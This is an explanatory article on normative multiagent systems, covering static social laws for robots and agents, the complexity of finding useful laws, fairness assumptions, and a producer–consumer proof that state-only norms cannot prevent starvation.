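# Social norms as restrictions on agents' actions, and the limits of static normative systems

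## What does it mean to coordinate agents by forbidding actions?

A normative system is a set of rules that coordinates independent agents by forbidding some of the actions available to them. Traffic law is the standard example. The agents may be robots, computer programs or people. Computer scientists have studied such rules formally since about 1990, at first calling them "social laws". They wanted machines with different owners and goals to share a space without colliding or blocking one another.

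Most of these rules are static, meaning that what they forbid depends only on the current state of the agents' surroundings. Huang, Ruan and colleagues pointed out in *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) that a static rule forbidding an action in some state forbids it whenever that state recurs. They also proved that static rules cannot achieve certain aims, and proposed rules with their own memory.

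### Agents, states and joint actions

Huang and colleagues model a multiagent system as a set of agents in an environment. The *environment state* is a complete description of the environment within the model. At each step, every agent picks one of the actions available to it in the current state. Together, these actions form the *joint action*, which moves the environment to a next state. A *transition relation* lists the states that can follow each state and joint action. There is always at least one, and sometimes there are several. An agent may see only part of the state. For example, a car's sensors detect the cars nearby, but not where those cars are heading.

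Take two vehicles that stop at the same moment where two narrow roads cross, one northbound and one westbound. Each can go or wait.

| Northbound vehicle | Westbound vehicle | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| go | go | crash |
| go | wait | northbound over, westbound still at the line |
| wait | go | westbound over, northbound still at the line |
| wait | wait | both still at the line |

The complete model also includes the state in which both vehicles are over, and a vehicle that is over or has crashed can only wait. The first two rows already show the difficulty, because the northbound vehicle's "go" ends in a safe crossing or a crash depending on what the other driver chooses. Moses and Tennenholtz conclude in *Artificial Social Systems* that if an agent waiting at an intersection may enter it at any moment, no other agent can have a plan that guarantees a safe crossing.

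### The case for social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) starts with mobile robots that share a building. The robots' paths cross, one robot takes an object that another needs, and bottlenecks form. There are two extreme ways to deal with these problems.

One way to coordinate robots is to have a single programmer write all their programs and work out every interaction beforehand. The motivating example was a project at Stanford to fill a new building with a hundred or so robots, but members of the department would each program their own. The population would also change, and nobody wants to reprogram every robot whenever one arrives or leaves. Another way is to have a central controller direct the robots while they run. Moses and Tennenholtz point out that the communication and processing this requires increase steeply with the number of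 agents, and that the whole system depends on one component.

The opposite extreme is to let everyone program the robots as they like and have the robots resolve conflicts as they arise, through an arbiter or by negotiating with each other. With no restrictions in advance, the arbiter may get more requests than it can handle, or the robots may have to negotiate at every step.

If every robot keeps to the right of the path, head-on collisions stop without any robot having to ask or bargain. Each programmer gives up plans that involve driving on the left, but can count on everyone else doing the same. Shoham and Tennenholtz put the single programmer at one end of a scale, as a law that dictates every action, and unrestricted negotiation at the other, as a law that forbids nothing. They wanted to reduce the need for arbiters and negotiation, not to abolish them. Moses and Tennenholtz likewise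 concede that some conflicts take more effort to prevent than to settle.

Another advantage of laws is that a designer can work them out before the system starts, usually with far more time and computing power than a robot that must decide what to do in the next second. The designer can also change the surroundings to make a good law easier to find, for instance by adding traffic lights. The authors acknowledge that this argument assumes the designer knows enough about the agents in advance and the agents obey.

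### Constraints and prediction

Shoham and Tennenholtz define a constraint as a pair (*a*, *φ*), where *a* is an action and *φ* is a condition, a sentence that is true in some states and false in others. The constraint forbids *a* in every state that satisfies *φ*. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. At the crossing, a law might consist of the single pair

(go, "a vehicle stands at the line on your right").

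The law is worded the same for everybody, but when both vehicles are at the line, it restricts only the northbound one, because the westbound vehicle comes from its right. The law's condition describes only the present state, so any law of this form is static.

The law also changes what an agent can expect from its own actions. Let *T*(*s*, *a*, *L*) be the set of states in which an agent may find itself after taking action *a* in state *s* while law *L* is in force. With no law, the set for the westbound vehicle when it goes is {over, crash}. Under the give-way law it is {over}, since the northbound vehicle may no longer drive into it. The northbound vehicle's set for "go" is now empty by definition, because the law forbids that action. In general, a stricter law can shrink these sets but never enlarge them. If *L′* is stricter than *L*, then *T*(*s*, *a*, *L′*) ⊆ *T*(*s*, *a*, *L*). A driver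 who knows the traffic rules can therefore predict more than one who knows nothing about the other cars, even without knowing what each of them will do.

The same prohibition thus gave the westbound vehicle certainty and took an option away from the northbound one. Moses and Tennenholtz call the search for a good compromise between liberal and strict laws the "golden mean" problem. Under a very liberal law, an agent has many possible plans, but few are sure to work because everyone else has many plans too. Under a very strict law, agents rarely get in each other's way but may be unable to achieve their goals. Give-way-to-the-right can also leave agents unable to move. If there is a vehicle on each of the four roads, every driver has somebody on the right, so all four wait forever. Shoham and Tennenholtz noted that naive laws of this kind soon lead to deadlock, and designed more elaborate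 traffic laws for their robots.

The law also determines how benefits are divided among agents. In an example from Moses and Tennenholtz, a rule that passengers must queue for the bus stops some from boarding first and secures fair service for the weaker or more polite. Moses and Tennenholtz expect that a given situation will usually have many acceptable laws and no single best one.

They set three minimum conditions for a normative system. The legal actions must be physically possible, every agent must have at least one legal action in every state, and an agent must always be able to tell which of its actions are legal. The case of the four stuck drivers meets all three conditions, since waiting is possible, legal and known to be legal. Ruling out such failures requires a separate statement of what the system should achieve.

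### Stating the objective: always, possibly, inevitably

That statement is the *objective*, the property that the designer wants the regulated system to have. Huang and colleagues write objectives in computation tree logic (CTL), a formal language for claims about how a system may develop. From any state the system can usually go on in several ways, and each unending sequence of states is a *path*. CTL combines a letter for paths (A for "on all paths", E for "on at least one path") with a letter for moments (G for "at every moment", F for "at some moment, now or later"). The later argument needs three of the combinations:

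- AG *p*, "always *p*": on every path, *p* holds at every moment.
- EF *p*, "possibly *p* at some time": on at least one path, *p* holds at some moment.
- AF *p*, "inevitably *p* at some time": on every path, *p* holds at some moment.

With ¬ for "not", the two-vehicle crossing shows how they come apart. Both vehicles start at the line.

| Law in force | AG ¬crash | EF (northbound over) | AF (northbound over) |
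|---|---|---|---|
| none | false | true | false |
| give way to the right | true | true | false |
| give way to the right; otherwise go | true | true | true |

The give-way law makes a crash impossible. The northbound vehicle can still cross, but may never do so, because the westbound driver has priority and may wait at the line forever. A single path where this happens makes the AF formula false, however unlikely that path is, because CTL contains no probabilities. The last row adds a second constraint, which forbids a vehicle at the line from waiting when no vehicle is at the line on its right. The westbound vehicle now has to go, and then the northbound one does too, but drivers at the line no longer have any choice.

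Formulas can also contain other formulas. For example, AG (waiting ⇒ AF over), where ⇒ stands for "if … then", means that whenever the vehicle is waiting, it will inevitably get over, though the formula sets no deadline. Replacing AF with EF makes the formula much weaker. Crossing then always remains possible while the vehicle waits, but the vehicle may never cross.

### Designed and emergent norms

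In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues call a norm *prescriptive* if the system's designer or administrator sets it, as with traffic laws, and *emergent* if it arises spontaneously from the agents' interactions.

Shoham and Tennenholtz turned to how conventions emerge in *On the emergence of social conventions* (1997), because a designer may not know the agents in advance, the agents may change, or good rules may be too hard to compute. They define a convention as a social law that leaves each agent exactly one action. In their simplest game, two agents each choose between two actions and gain if their choices match but lose if they differ, so either action could be the convention. Agents meet repeatedly at random, and each chooses the action that has brought it the highest total reward. For a class of games, they proved that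 a population following this rule eventually settles on a convention that its members have reason to accept.

Groups of language-model agents can also settle on a shared convention. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents meet in random pairs and pick one of ten letters. Both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and its prompts did not mention that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by the fifteenth round, but the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Some letters won far more often than others, even with models whose agents initially showed no preference.

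These agents coordinated, but nobody had chosen what they would coordinate on, which is the main drawback of relying on emergence. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that emergent norms can be inefficient, unstable or unjust, and describes a hybrid approach in which agents start from designed norms and adapt them. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), research is still largely divided between treating norms as explicit rules and treating them as regularities that count as norms once enough agents follow them. The question of what static rules can achieve belongs to the first approach, because it assumes a designer who has an objective and can write down a rule.

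### Regimentation and enforcement

A designer must also decide how to get agents to follow the norm. *Regimentation* means building the system so that agents cannot violate the norm. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a computer system that only authorised users can log in to. *Enforcement* means letting agents violate the norm but imposing a sanction when they do, such as a fine or social disapproval. At the crossing, a device that locks the northbound vehicle's brakes would regiment the give-way law, and a camera used to issue fines would enforce it.

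Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish regimentation, which makes the states in which someone has broken the norm unreachable, from enforcement, which leaves those states reachable but makes entering them irrational. Some norms are not suited to regimentation, such as the paper's example of the duty to return library books within two weeks. Where there is a choice, people commonly assume that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible, because a lawmaker cannot foresee every case in which breaking the rule would be sensible. According to the paper, such assumptions have had little formal study.

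*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats the choice as a design decision for AI agents that run buildings, and identifies a limit on what blocking actions can achieve. If a norm concerns a physical state, the designer can block commands that would breach it but cannot rule out breaches from other causes. For example, a controller can refuse to heat a room past 25 degrees, but the room may still get hotter than that on a hot afternoon.

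In the formal model, regimentation deletes the transitions that a norm forbids, and the objective must hold on the paths that remain. Shoham and Tennenholtz get the same effect by assuming that every agent obeys. Huang and colleagues also treat norms as hard constraints. Alechina and colleagues concentrate on regimented norms for brevity, but note that their method adapts easily to sanctions. The main results on static norms, and on the norms with memory that go beyond them, therefore concern rules that a designer writes and agents cannot break.

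## What can rules that look only at the current state achieve?

Static rules can coordinate a group of agents if the designer knows their environment well and has a clear objective. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed this for robots driving on a square grid, and proved how long a robot needs to reach its destination under different traffic laws.

### Robots on a grid

The grid has *n* rows and *n* columns, where *n* is even. Each of *m* robots occupies one square, and at every step it either moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is. Two robots collide if they are on the same square. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, or *c* units of each if the robot starts from rest, where *c* is greater than 1. At random times a robot receives a destination, which it must pass through but need not stop at. For example, ten robots might move around a grid with *n* = 100, which has 10,000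 squares.

Traffic Law 1 suits robots that cannot sense each other. It requires them all to follow one loop that covers the whole grid. They go up the rightmost column, left along the top row, down one square, right as far as the second-to-last column, down again, and so on to the bottom row, which leads back to the rightmost column. Every robot must advance one square per step, so the gaps between them never change and they cannot collide.

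The loop visits every square, so a robot reaches any goal within the order of *n*² steps. But a robot on the 100 by 100 grid has to drive 9,999 steps to reach even the square directly behind it. The law also leaves the robot's programmer nothing to decide, because it allows exactly one move from each square.

Robots that can sense others on adjacent squares, including diagonally, could take turns moving, one at a time. But with *m* robots, a trip that takes a lone robot *t* steps would then take up to the order of *m* × *t* steps, or about 1,000 steps for a 100-step trip with ten robots. Robots might also block each other, and a fixed rota does not suit a building where people keep adding and removing robots.

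Traffic Law 2 uses the same sensors to do better. It assumes that *m* is at most of the order of √*n*, so ten robots need a grid of very roughly 100 by 100, and a hundred robots need one of 10,000 by 10,000. The law divides the grid into blocks of 2*m* by 2*m* squares, which here means 25 blocks of 20 by 20. The lines between the blocks are one-way lanes. Horizontal lanes run alternately right and left, and vertical lanes alternately down and up. Where lanes meet, the robot that arrived first goes first, and in a tie the robot on the vertical lane does. A robot may change between horizontal and vertical lanes only a small fixed number of times before it turns into a block. (Order of arrival and the number of turns so far are facts about the past, so these two clauses are not static as worded.)

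Inside the block that contains its goal, the robot drives along the lowest row, waits there for slightly more than 2*n* time units, and then heads for the opposite corner. It can choose a path through any square it needs, but the path must take exactly 4*m* − 2 steps, the fewest possible, so every step brings it one square closer to the corner. A robot that set off earlier is therefore always closer than one that set off later, and the two are never on the same square.

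Under Traffic Law 2, a robot can reach any goal within *t* + 2*n* + *o*(*n*) time units, where *t* is the time it would need if it were alone and *o*(*n*) stands for terms that become negligible compared with *n* as *n* grows. For a goal 100 steps away on the 100 by 100 grid, that is 300 units plus the *o*(*n*) terms, or about three times as long as the robot would need alone. The extra terms still matter on such a small grid, since crossing a single block already takes 38 steps. The advantage over Traffic Law 1 is much greater on larger grids. With *n* = 10,000, the tour of Traffic Law 1 has 100 million steps, while a goal 10,000 steps away takes about 30,000 time units under Traffic Law 2.

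Most of the delay comes from the wait inside the block, when the robot can switch its engine off, so on long trips it uses hardly more energy than it would alone. If time matters more than energy, the designer can drop the wait so that a trip takes about *ct*. Shoham and Tennenholtz infer that building robots that accelerate quickly and with little energy may be more worthwhile than giving them sophisticated communication.

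Another law, Traffic Law 5, is for more crowded grids, where *m* is of the order of *n* but still below it. It treats the whole grid as one block that the robots circle repeatedly. The robots never stop and don't sense each other. They can reach any goal within 4*n* time units, but a robot with several destinations may not be able to visit them all in one lap.

| Law | Must robots sense each other? | Time for a goal *t* steps away | For *n* = 100, *t* = 100, ten robots |
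|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Law 1 | no | order of *n*² | up to 9,999 |
| taking turns | yes | order of *m* × *t* | about 1,000 |
| Traffic Law 2 | yes | *t* + 2*n* + *o*(*n*) | 300 plus lower-order terms |
| Traffic Law 2 without the wait | yes | about *ct* | about 150 if *c* = 1.5 |
| Traffic Law 5 | no | 4*n* | 400 |

These results assume an idealised grid with no obstacles, and robots that move in step and always obey the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz present the example mainly to show that good laws can exist. Finding these laws took considerable ingenuity, so the next question is whether a computer could find them.

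### Useful laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz mark some of an agent's states as *focal states*, which the agent may need to reach or start from. A *legal plan* assigns to each state an action that the law allows there. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states *s*₁ and *s*₂, an agent in *s*₁ has a legal plan that is certain to take it through *s*₂, whatever the other agents do within the law.

On the grid, every square can be focal. A law that forbids all movement prevents every collision but isn't useful, because no agent can reach its goal. Traffic Law 1 is slow but useful, because the definition requires only that an agent can reach its goal, however long that takes.

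Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law, or reporting that none exists, is *NP-complete*. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them, and a polynomial-time method for one would yield one for all.

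The proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a search for a law. The task in 3-SAT is to choose which variables are true so that every clause in a list holds. For the clauses "*x* or *y* or not *z*" and "not *x* or *y* or *z*", the agent has to get from state 1 to state 2 to state 3, one step for each clause. In state 1 it can try the actions named "*x*", "*y*" and "not *z*", and in state 2 "not *x*", "*y*" and "*z*". Each of these actions moves the agent forward only if the law forbids the opposite action. Another action always takes the agent back to state 1, and states 1 and 3 are focal.

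A law that forbids "not *x*" and "not *y*" is useful here, because the agent can take "*x*" and then "*y*". Making *x* and *y* true also satisfies both clauses. In general, the agent can never rely on "*x*" in one state and "not *x*" in another, since each works only if the law forbids the other. So a useful law exists exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses. The difficulty is a small example of the trade-off between liberal and strict laws.

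Shoham and Tennenholtz don't regard this result as entirely negative, because the designer can do the search before the system starts. They also looked for special cases that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Let *N* be the number of an agent's states, and suppose that the number of transitions that can lead out of a state grows only with log *N*. That restriction is not enough by itself. The problem does become polynomial if all of the following hold as well:

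- There is a fixed limit on the number of focal states.
- Between any two focal states there is a legal plan that always passes through the same sequence of states.
- Between any two focal states there is a legal plan of at most the order of log *N* / log log *N* steps.

If the designer drops any one of these conditions, the problem is NP-complete again. The limit on plan length comes from counting paths. With log *N* ways to continue at each step and log *N* / log log *N* steps, there are (log *N*)^(log *N* / log log *N*) paths. This equals *N*, so a computer can search them all.

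The conditions are very restrictive. A robot on the 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 positions, for which log *N* / log log *N* is about four. The formula gives only an order of magnitude, but a robot may need 198 steps to go from one corner to the opposite one, and every square is a possible goal. Shoham and Tennenholtz do not say how often the conditions hold in practice.

Another special case looks more realistic. An agent's state often consists of separate components, such as a robot's location, its orientation and the position of its arm. A given law may not affect every component. Rules about closing windows, for example, do not affect where a robot ends up after it turns left. If there are about log *N* components with a few possible values each, and only a few laws affect each component, the problem can be solved in polynomial time without the other conditions.

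### From destinations to formulas

A designer may want more than a way to get from one focal state to another. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) reports that van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge restated the problem in 2007 in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), whose formulas describe what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. The designer's objective can then be any ATL formula, and deciding whether some law achieves it is still NP-complete. If the objective describes only a state, without reference to time or abilities, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

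Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, also make the laws themselves more expressive by letting the condition attached to an action be any ATL formula. A law could then allow a robot to enter a corridor only in states where the robot can get out again whatever the others do. They proved that finding such laws remains NP-complete, even when the designer needs several laws at once. They left open the case of laws that refer to the past, which they expect to be far harder.

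A law can be represented more simply as a list of the transitions it forbids. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Conservative Social Laws* (2012), describe a system by a set of states *S* and a set *R* of pairs (*s*, *s′*) such that the system can pass from *s* to *s′* in one step. A normative system *η* is the subset of *R* that the law forbids. The only requirement is that every state the system can reach under the law has a permitted transition out of it. Applying the law means deleting the transitions in *η* from *R*, and the law is *effective* if the objective, a CTL formula, is true of the system that remains.

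At the crossing of the two narrow roads, four transitions lead out of the state in which both vehicles are at the line. The give-way-to-the-right rule deletes the transition to the crash and the transition to the state in which the northbound vehicle has crossed.

This representation also makes it easier to see why finding an effective law is difficult. A computer can check in polynomial time whether a given law is effective, but a system with only 100 transitions has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to try one by one.

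*On the Logic of Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) presents Normative Temporal Logic, which replaces CTL's "on all paths" and "on at least one path" with "obligatory under *η*" and "permissible under *η*", where *η* names a normative system. A single formula can therefore refer to several normative systems, for instance to express that one rules out crashes and another does not.

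The drawback of this generality is that a list of forbidden transitions may not specify what any individual agent should do. Forbidding only the transition to the crash describes a safe crossing, but neither driver can comply alone because neither knows whether the other will go. Dell'Anna and colleagues similarly note that agents in traffic do not directly control whether they collide, so the designer has to find a rule about something they do control, such as speed.

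### Choosing among laws that work

Often many laws achieve the objective, so a designer needs a way to choose among them. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposes two criteria, minimality and simplicity. A useful law is *minimal* if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. A minimal law leaves agents more room to adapt if their goals or surroundings change.

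Their example is a circular track with *n* stations and several robots. At each step, a robot moves one station clockwise or anticlockwise, or stays where it is. It can see whether the two nearest stations in each direction are occupied. The easiest law is that every robot always moves clockwise. No robots collide, and each can reach any station within *n* − 1 steps. But this law is much stricter than necessary, since a robot with no others nearby could safely stay or turn back.

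A more liberal law forbids a robot to stay if the station directly behind it is occupied, and allows it to move back only if both stations behind it are free. Moving clockwise is always legal. To see that this is safe, imagine one robot following another:

- If the leader is one station ahead, it has to move on, and the follower can take its place.
- If the leader is two stations ahead, it may stay but not move back, so the station between them is free for the follower.
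- If the leader is three stations ahead, it may move back one station while the follower moves forward one, and they end up next to each other.

This law is minimal. If it also allowed a robot to stay still when another was directly behind it, it would have to forbid the one behind from moving forward. There can be more than one minimal law. The mirror image of this one, which always allows anticlockwise movement, works equally well.

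*Simplicity* concerns how much an agent must be able to tell apart to follow a law. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz put two of an agent's states in the same class if the law allows the same actions in both. A law is *simpler* than another if it merges some of the other's classes and splits none, and a useful law is *simple* if no useful law is simpler. "Always clockwise" has a single class, so robots can follow it without sensing their surroundings. The more liberal law has three classes, which depend on what is behind the robot, so a faulty rear sensor could cause a crash. For a similar reason, a road authority might ban overtaking at night on country roads, where drivers cannot rely on seeing oncoming traffic.

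On the circular track, no law is both minimal and simple. "Always clockwise" is simpler than any useful law with more than one class, but every useful law with only one class is stricter than necessary when a robot has nobody nearby. The designer therefore has to choose between giving the robots more freedom and making the law independent of their sensors.

On the square grid there is no such conflict. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz examine a law much like Traffic Law 5, under which robots move right along the bottom row, left along the top row and down the leftmost column. They move up at the lower right corner and in the second column from the left, and everywhere else they may choose between up and left. A robot needs to know only its own position. A lap takes 4(*n* − 1) steps on an *n* by *n* grid, so a 100 by 100 grid takes 396 steps, and the law works there for up to 396 robots if they all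 start on different border squares. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proved that the law is both minimal and simple.

Neither criterion makes the search for a law easier. It is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) to decide whether a useful law would remain useful without one particular prohibition. It is also NP-hard to decide whether there is a useful law with a single class for each agent.

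*Conservative Social Laws* adds the criterion that a law should change as little as possible, because people accept a law more readily if it stays close to what they already do. The most obvious measure of change is the number of transitions the law deletes, but this can count changes that make no difference. Suppose an administrator can lend a laptop to any of three teachers, who can pass it to each other, and the objective mentions only whether some teacher has it. Forbidding the administrator to hand it to one of the three deletes a transition without affecting the truth of any formula about the laptop. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore also consider measuring change after merging states that no formula can tell apart.

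### The common form of static laws

These laws are all functions of the current state. Shoham and Tennenholtz attach a condition on the state to each action, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give each agent a function from its states to the actions it must not take. Laws that forbid transitions also fit this description, because each transition starts from a particular state. Galimullin and Kuijer's conditions can concern the future, but they depend only on what is possible from the current state, and that is the same each time the state occurs.

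Huang and colleagues write this common form as a function *δ*: *S* → 𝒫(*Act*), which assigns to each environment state the set of joint actions that the law forbids there. The set may be empty, but it may never contain every available joint action. With the northbound vehicle's action written first, the give-way law has

*δ*(both at the line) = {(go, go), (go, wait)}.

The function has no input for how the vehicles got there, how long they have waited or who went first last time. If the same two drivers meet at the line every morning, the northbound one has to give way every time.

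## What goes wrong when the same state always brings the same prohibition?

The northbound driver who gives way every morning waits only a few seconds, because the westbound vehicle crosses once and leaves. If the westbound vehicle could return to the line before the northbound one moved, the same rule could keep the northbound driver waiting forever. Huang and colleagues use a small market with this feature to prove that there are objectives that no static norm can achieve.

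### One producer and two consumers

The market has one producer, which makes one item per round, and two consumers that always want an item. Each round has two steps. In the asking step, any consumer with no request outstanding sends one to the producer. In the serving step, the producer serves as many consumers as it can, which is one. In the next round, the served consumer asks again, while the other's request still stands.

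Once the market is running, it is always in one of three states:

- *Both waiting*: both requests are in, and the producer is about to serve one of them.
- *Only 2 waiting*: the producer has just served consumer 1, which has not yet asked again.
- *Only 1 waiting*: the producer has just served consumer 2, which has not yet asked again.

The last two states always lead back to the first. The producer has a choice only when both consumers are waiting, and it faces that choice in the same state every round.

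Only three static norms are therefore possible in this market. The agents can do only one thing in the asking step, so a norm cannot forbid it. When both consumers are waiting, a norm can forbid serving consumer 1, forbid serving consumer 2, or forbid neither.

Huang and colleagues consider two objectives. Let asked₁ be true while consumer 1 has a request with the producer, and served₁ be true when it has no unmet demand, and likewise for consumer 2. With ∧ for "and", the objectives are:

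*φ*₁ = AG (asked₁ ⇒ EF served₁) ∧ AG (asked₂ ⇒ EF served₂)

*φ*₂ = AG (asked₁ ⇒ AF served₁) ∧ AG (asked₂ ⇒ AF served₂)

The objective *φ*₁ requires that whenever a consumer has asked, it is still possible that the producer will serve it. *φ*₂ is stronger because it requires that the producer be certain to serve the consumer eventually.

| What the norm forbids when both are waiting | *φ*₁: service always possible | *φ*₂: service inevitable |
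|---|---|---|
| serving consumer 1 | false | false |
| serving consumer 2 | false | false |
| nothing | true | false |

If the norm forbids serving consumer 1, the producer has to serve consumer 2 in every round. No path then leads to a state in which the producer has met consumer 1's request, so even the weaker objective fails. Forbidding service to consumer 2 leaves consumer 2's request unmet in the same way.

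If the norm forbids nothing, the producer can serve either consumer in any round, which satisfies *φ*₁. But it can also pick consumer 1 every time. The market then alternates forever between "both waiting" and "only 2 waiting", and consumer 2 never gets an item. This path is legal, so *φ*₂ is false.

This proves their Proposition 1, that there is a multiagent system in which no static norm achieves both *φ*₁ and *φ*₂. Since *φ*₂ implies *φ*₁, no static norm achieves *φ*₂ in that system. The market meets *φ*₁ without any norm.

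The argument also holds for more than two consumers. Suppose a hundred consumers all want an item in every round and the producer makes ninety-nine per round. A norm has to leave the producer at least one legal action when everybody is waiting. A static norm makes that action legal every time this state recurs, so the producer may repeat it forever and never supply the consumer it leaves out. Computer scientists call this *starvation*. To prevent it by restricting the producer, a norm has to forbid an action that it allowed earlier in the same state, for instance by keeping track of whose turn it is.

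The same problem arises outside markets. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (2025) describes a crossing where one vehicle shuttles between north and south and another between east and west. If both go at once, they crash. Suppose each vehicle must have a plan that guarantees it can travel back and forth safely, whatever the other does within the rules. The east–west vehicle may stay parked in the east, so the north–south vehicle must be able to cross safely in both directions while it is there. A static norm can ensure this only by forbidding the parked vehicle to go both when the other is in the north and when the other is in the south, but then the parked vehicle can never leave. The paper's norm instead works like a traffic light, forbidding one vehicle to go at one step and the other at the next.

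### A fair producer

One might reply that no sensible producer would serve the same customer forever. If the producer is fair, the market already satisfies *φ*₂, so no norm is needed.

This is true, but it depends on what "fair" means. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, classify the assumptions that computer scientists make when they want to prove that something good will eventually happen. A fairness assumption declares some endless paths unfair, and the objective then only has to hold on the others. The two classic versions are:

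- *Weak fairness* excludes a path if, from some point on, a task is possible at every moment but never happens.
- *Strong fairness* excludes a path if, from some point on, a task is possible again and again but never happens.

Weak fairness does not help consumer 2. The producer cannot serve anyone during the asking step, so serving consumer 2 is never continuously possible, and the path on which consumer 2 starves counts as weakly fair. Strong fairness excludes that path. Van Glabbeek and Höfner make the same point with a clerk who looks after three windows and cannot start on a new customer while busy with another. A clerk who only ever serves the first window violates none of the versions of weak fairness they had considered up to that point.

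With strong fairness the market meets *φ*₂, but only if the producer really behaves that way. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call this a conditional guarantee, and write that if the system does not behave fairly, "all bets are off". They consider fairness assumptions unwarranted by default. In their example, Bob keeps phoning Alice, and each time she either answers or does something else, such as eating an apple. All the usual fairness assumptions imply that Bob eventually gets through, but Alice may not want to talk to him, and nothing stops her from eating apples forever.

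They do allow exceptions. A protocol that resends lost messages over an unreliable channel can work only if the channel sometimes delivers them, so anyone checking the protocol for other faults has to assume that it does. But a producer, unlike a channel, may have a reason to favour one customer.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner also propose a weaker assumption, *justness*, which they think is safe to make in general. Under justness, if some agents could do something together, at least one of them will eventually do something, though not necessarily that joint action. While Alice and Bob talk in London, justness guarantees that Cateline in Paris gets to eat her croissant, because their calls don't involve her. It guarantees nothing to consumer 2, who needs the producer while the producer is busy with consumer 1. So justness is too weak when agents compete for the same thing, which is the kind of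 case that calls for a norm.

A producer whose choice depends only on the current state will serve the same consumer every time, for the same reason that a static norm fails. Unless it chooses at random, it needs a memory of its own to be fair. A clerk who serves *n* windows in order only has to remember which window comes next. But if customers come and go, one may be away whenever the clerk reaches their window, and strong fairness does not allow the clerk to miss that customer forever. Van Glabbeek and Höfner cite a proof by Fischer and Paterson that a strongly fair clerk needs at least *n*! memory states. For ten windows that is 3,628,800, compared with ten for a weakly fair clerk.

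Assuming fairness therefore moves the memory from the norm into the agent. This works if the designer also writes the producer's program and can require fairness in its specification. But designers use norms largely because other people write the agents' programs, as with the robots at Stanford.

### Tossing a coin

A producer that tosses a fair coin in every round needs no memory. The probability that it leaves consumer 2 unserved for *n* rounds in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for ten rounds and one in a million for twenty. This probability goes to zero as *n* grows, so the producer eventually serves consumer 2 with probability one.

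*φ*₂ is still false, because the path on which the coin always favours consumer 1 counts even though its probability is zero.

A designer may not need to care about such a path. Suppose a system has finitely many states, and some outcome can still come about from every state it can reach. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that the outcome then happens on every path that is strongly fair towards each individual transition, and that it happens with probability one whatever positive probabilities the transitions have. So if the producer chooses at random, the weaker objective *φ*₁ already ensures that the outcome happens with probability one. If that satisfies the designer, Proposition 1 is no obstacle and the designer can leave the market unregulated.

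But the probabilities have to stay fixed. Suppose the producer picks consumer 2 with probability 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Consumer 2 has a chance in every round, yet the probability that it never gets an item is about 29%.

Even if a fair coin decides who gets each item, there is no limit on how long a consumer may wait. In a million rounds, each consumer gets about 500,000 items. After each one, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the next ten items all go to the other consumer, so each consumer will go ten or more rounds without an item nearly 500 times. If the two took turns, neither would miss two rounds in a row.

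A norm of this kind can only forbid actions. It can't require an agent to mix them in some proportion, so it can't make the producer toss a coin. Relying on a random producer is therefore as much an assumption about the agent as relying on a fair one. The designer could instead put the coin in the environment, where everyone can see it, and forbid the producer to serve anyone but the consumer it shows. This norm is static because the coin is part of the current state, and it guarantees service with probability one from any producer, however biased. But it still doesn't achieve *φ*₂, since the coin may fall the same way forever.

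### Restricting the consumers instead

So far only the producer has had anything to decide. In the model, a consumer that has received its goods starts its job again in the next round and automatically sends a new request. Suppose instead that consumers could hold back. A norm could then forbid a consumer to ask while another is already waiting, which in Shoham and Tennenholtz's notation is the constraint

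(ask, "another consumer is already waiting").

At the start nobody is waiting, so both consumers may ask. Say the producer serves consumer 1. Consumer 2 is still waiting, so consumer 1 may not ask again yet. In the next serving step there is only one request, and the producer has to meet it. Now nobody is waiting and both may ask again. The producer can still favour consumer 1 whenever it has a choice, but consumer 2 always gets the next item. So *φ*₂ is true, even though the norm is static and doesn't restrict the producer. The norm doesn't reduce output either, since the producer can still supply an item in every round.

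The reason is that agents can tell from the state who got the last item only during the asking step, when that consumer has no outstanding request. By the serving step that consumer has asked again, so the producer chooses without the information it needs to choose fairly. A norm that restricts the consumers applies one step earlier, while the state still contains that information.

This shows how much Proposition 1 depends on which actions the norm can forbid and on what the state reveals, though it doesn't refute the proposition for the market as Huang and colleagues define it. A designer who cannot find a static norm should first check whether restricting another agent, or the same agent at another moment, would work. But if the consumers belong to other people and can send messages whenever they like, the designer may be unable to stop them from asking.

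### Rules that depend on the past

Static norms are inadequate whenever two different histories lead to the same state but should bring different prohibitions. Taking turns is one example, and the table lists common cases.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the current state may not show |
|---|---|---|
| taking turns | serve the consumer that missed out last time | who got the last item |
| counting | make at most *n* support requests in a fixed period | how many requests the agent has made |
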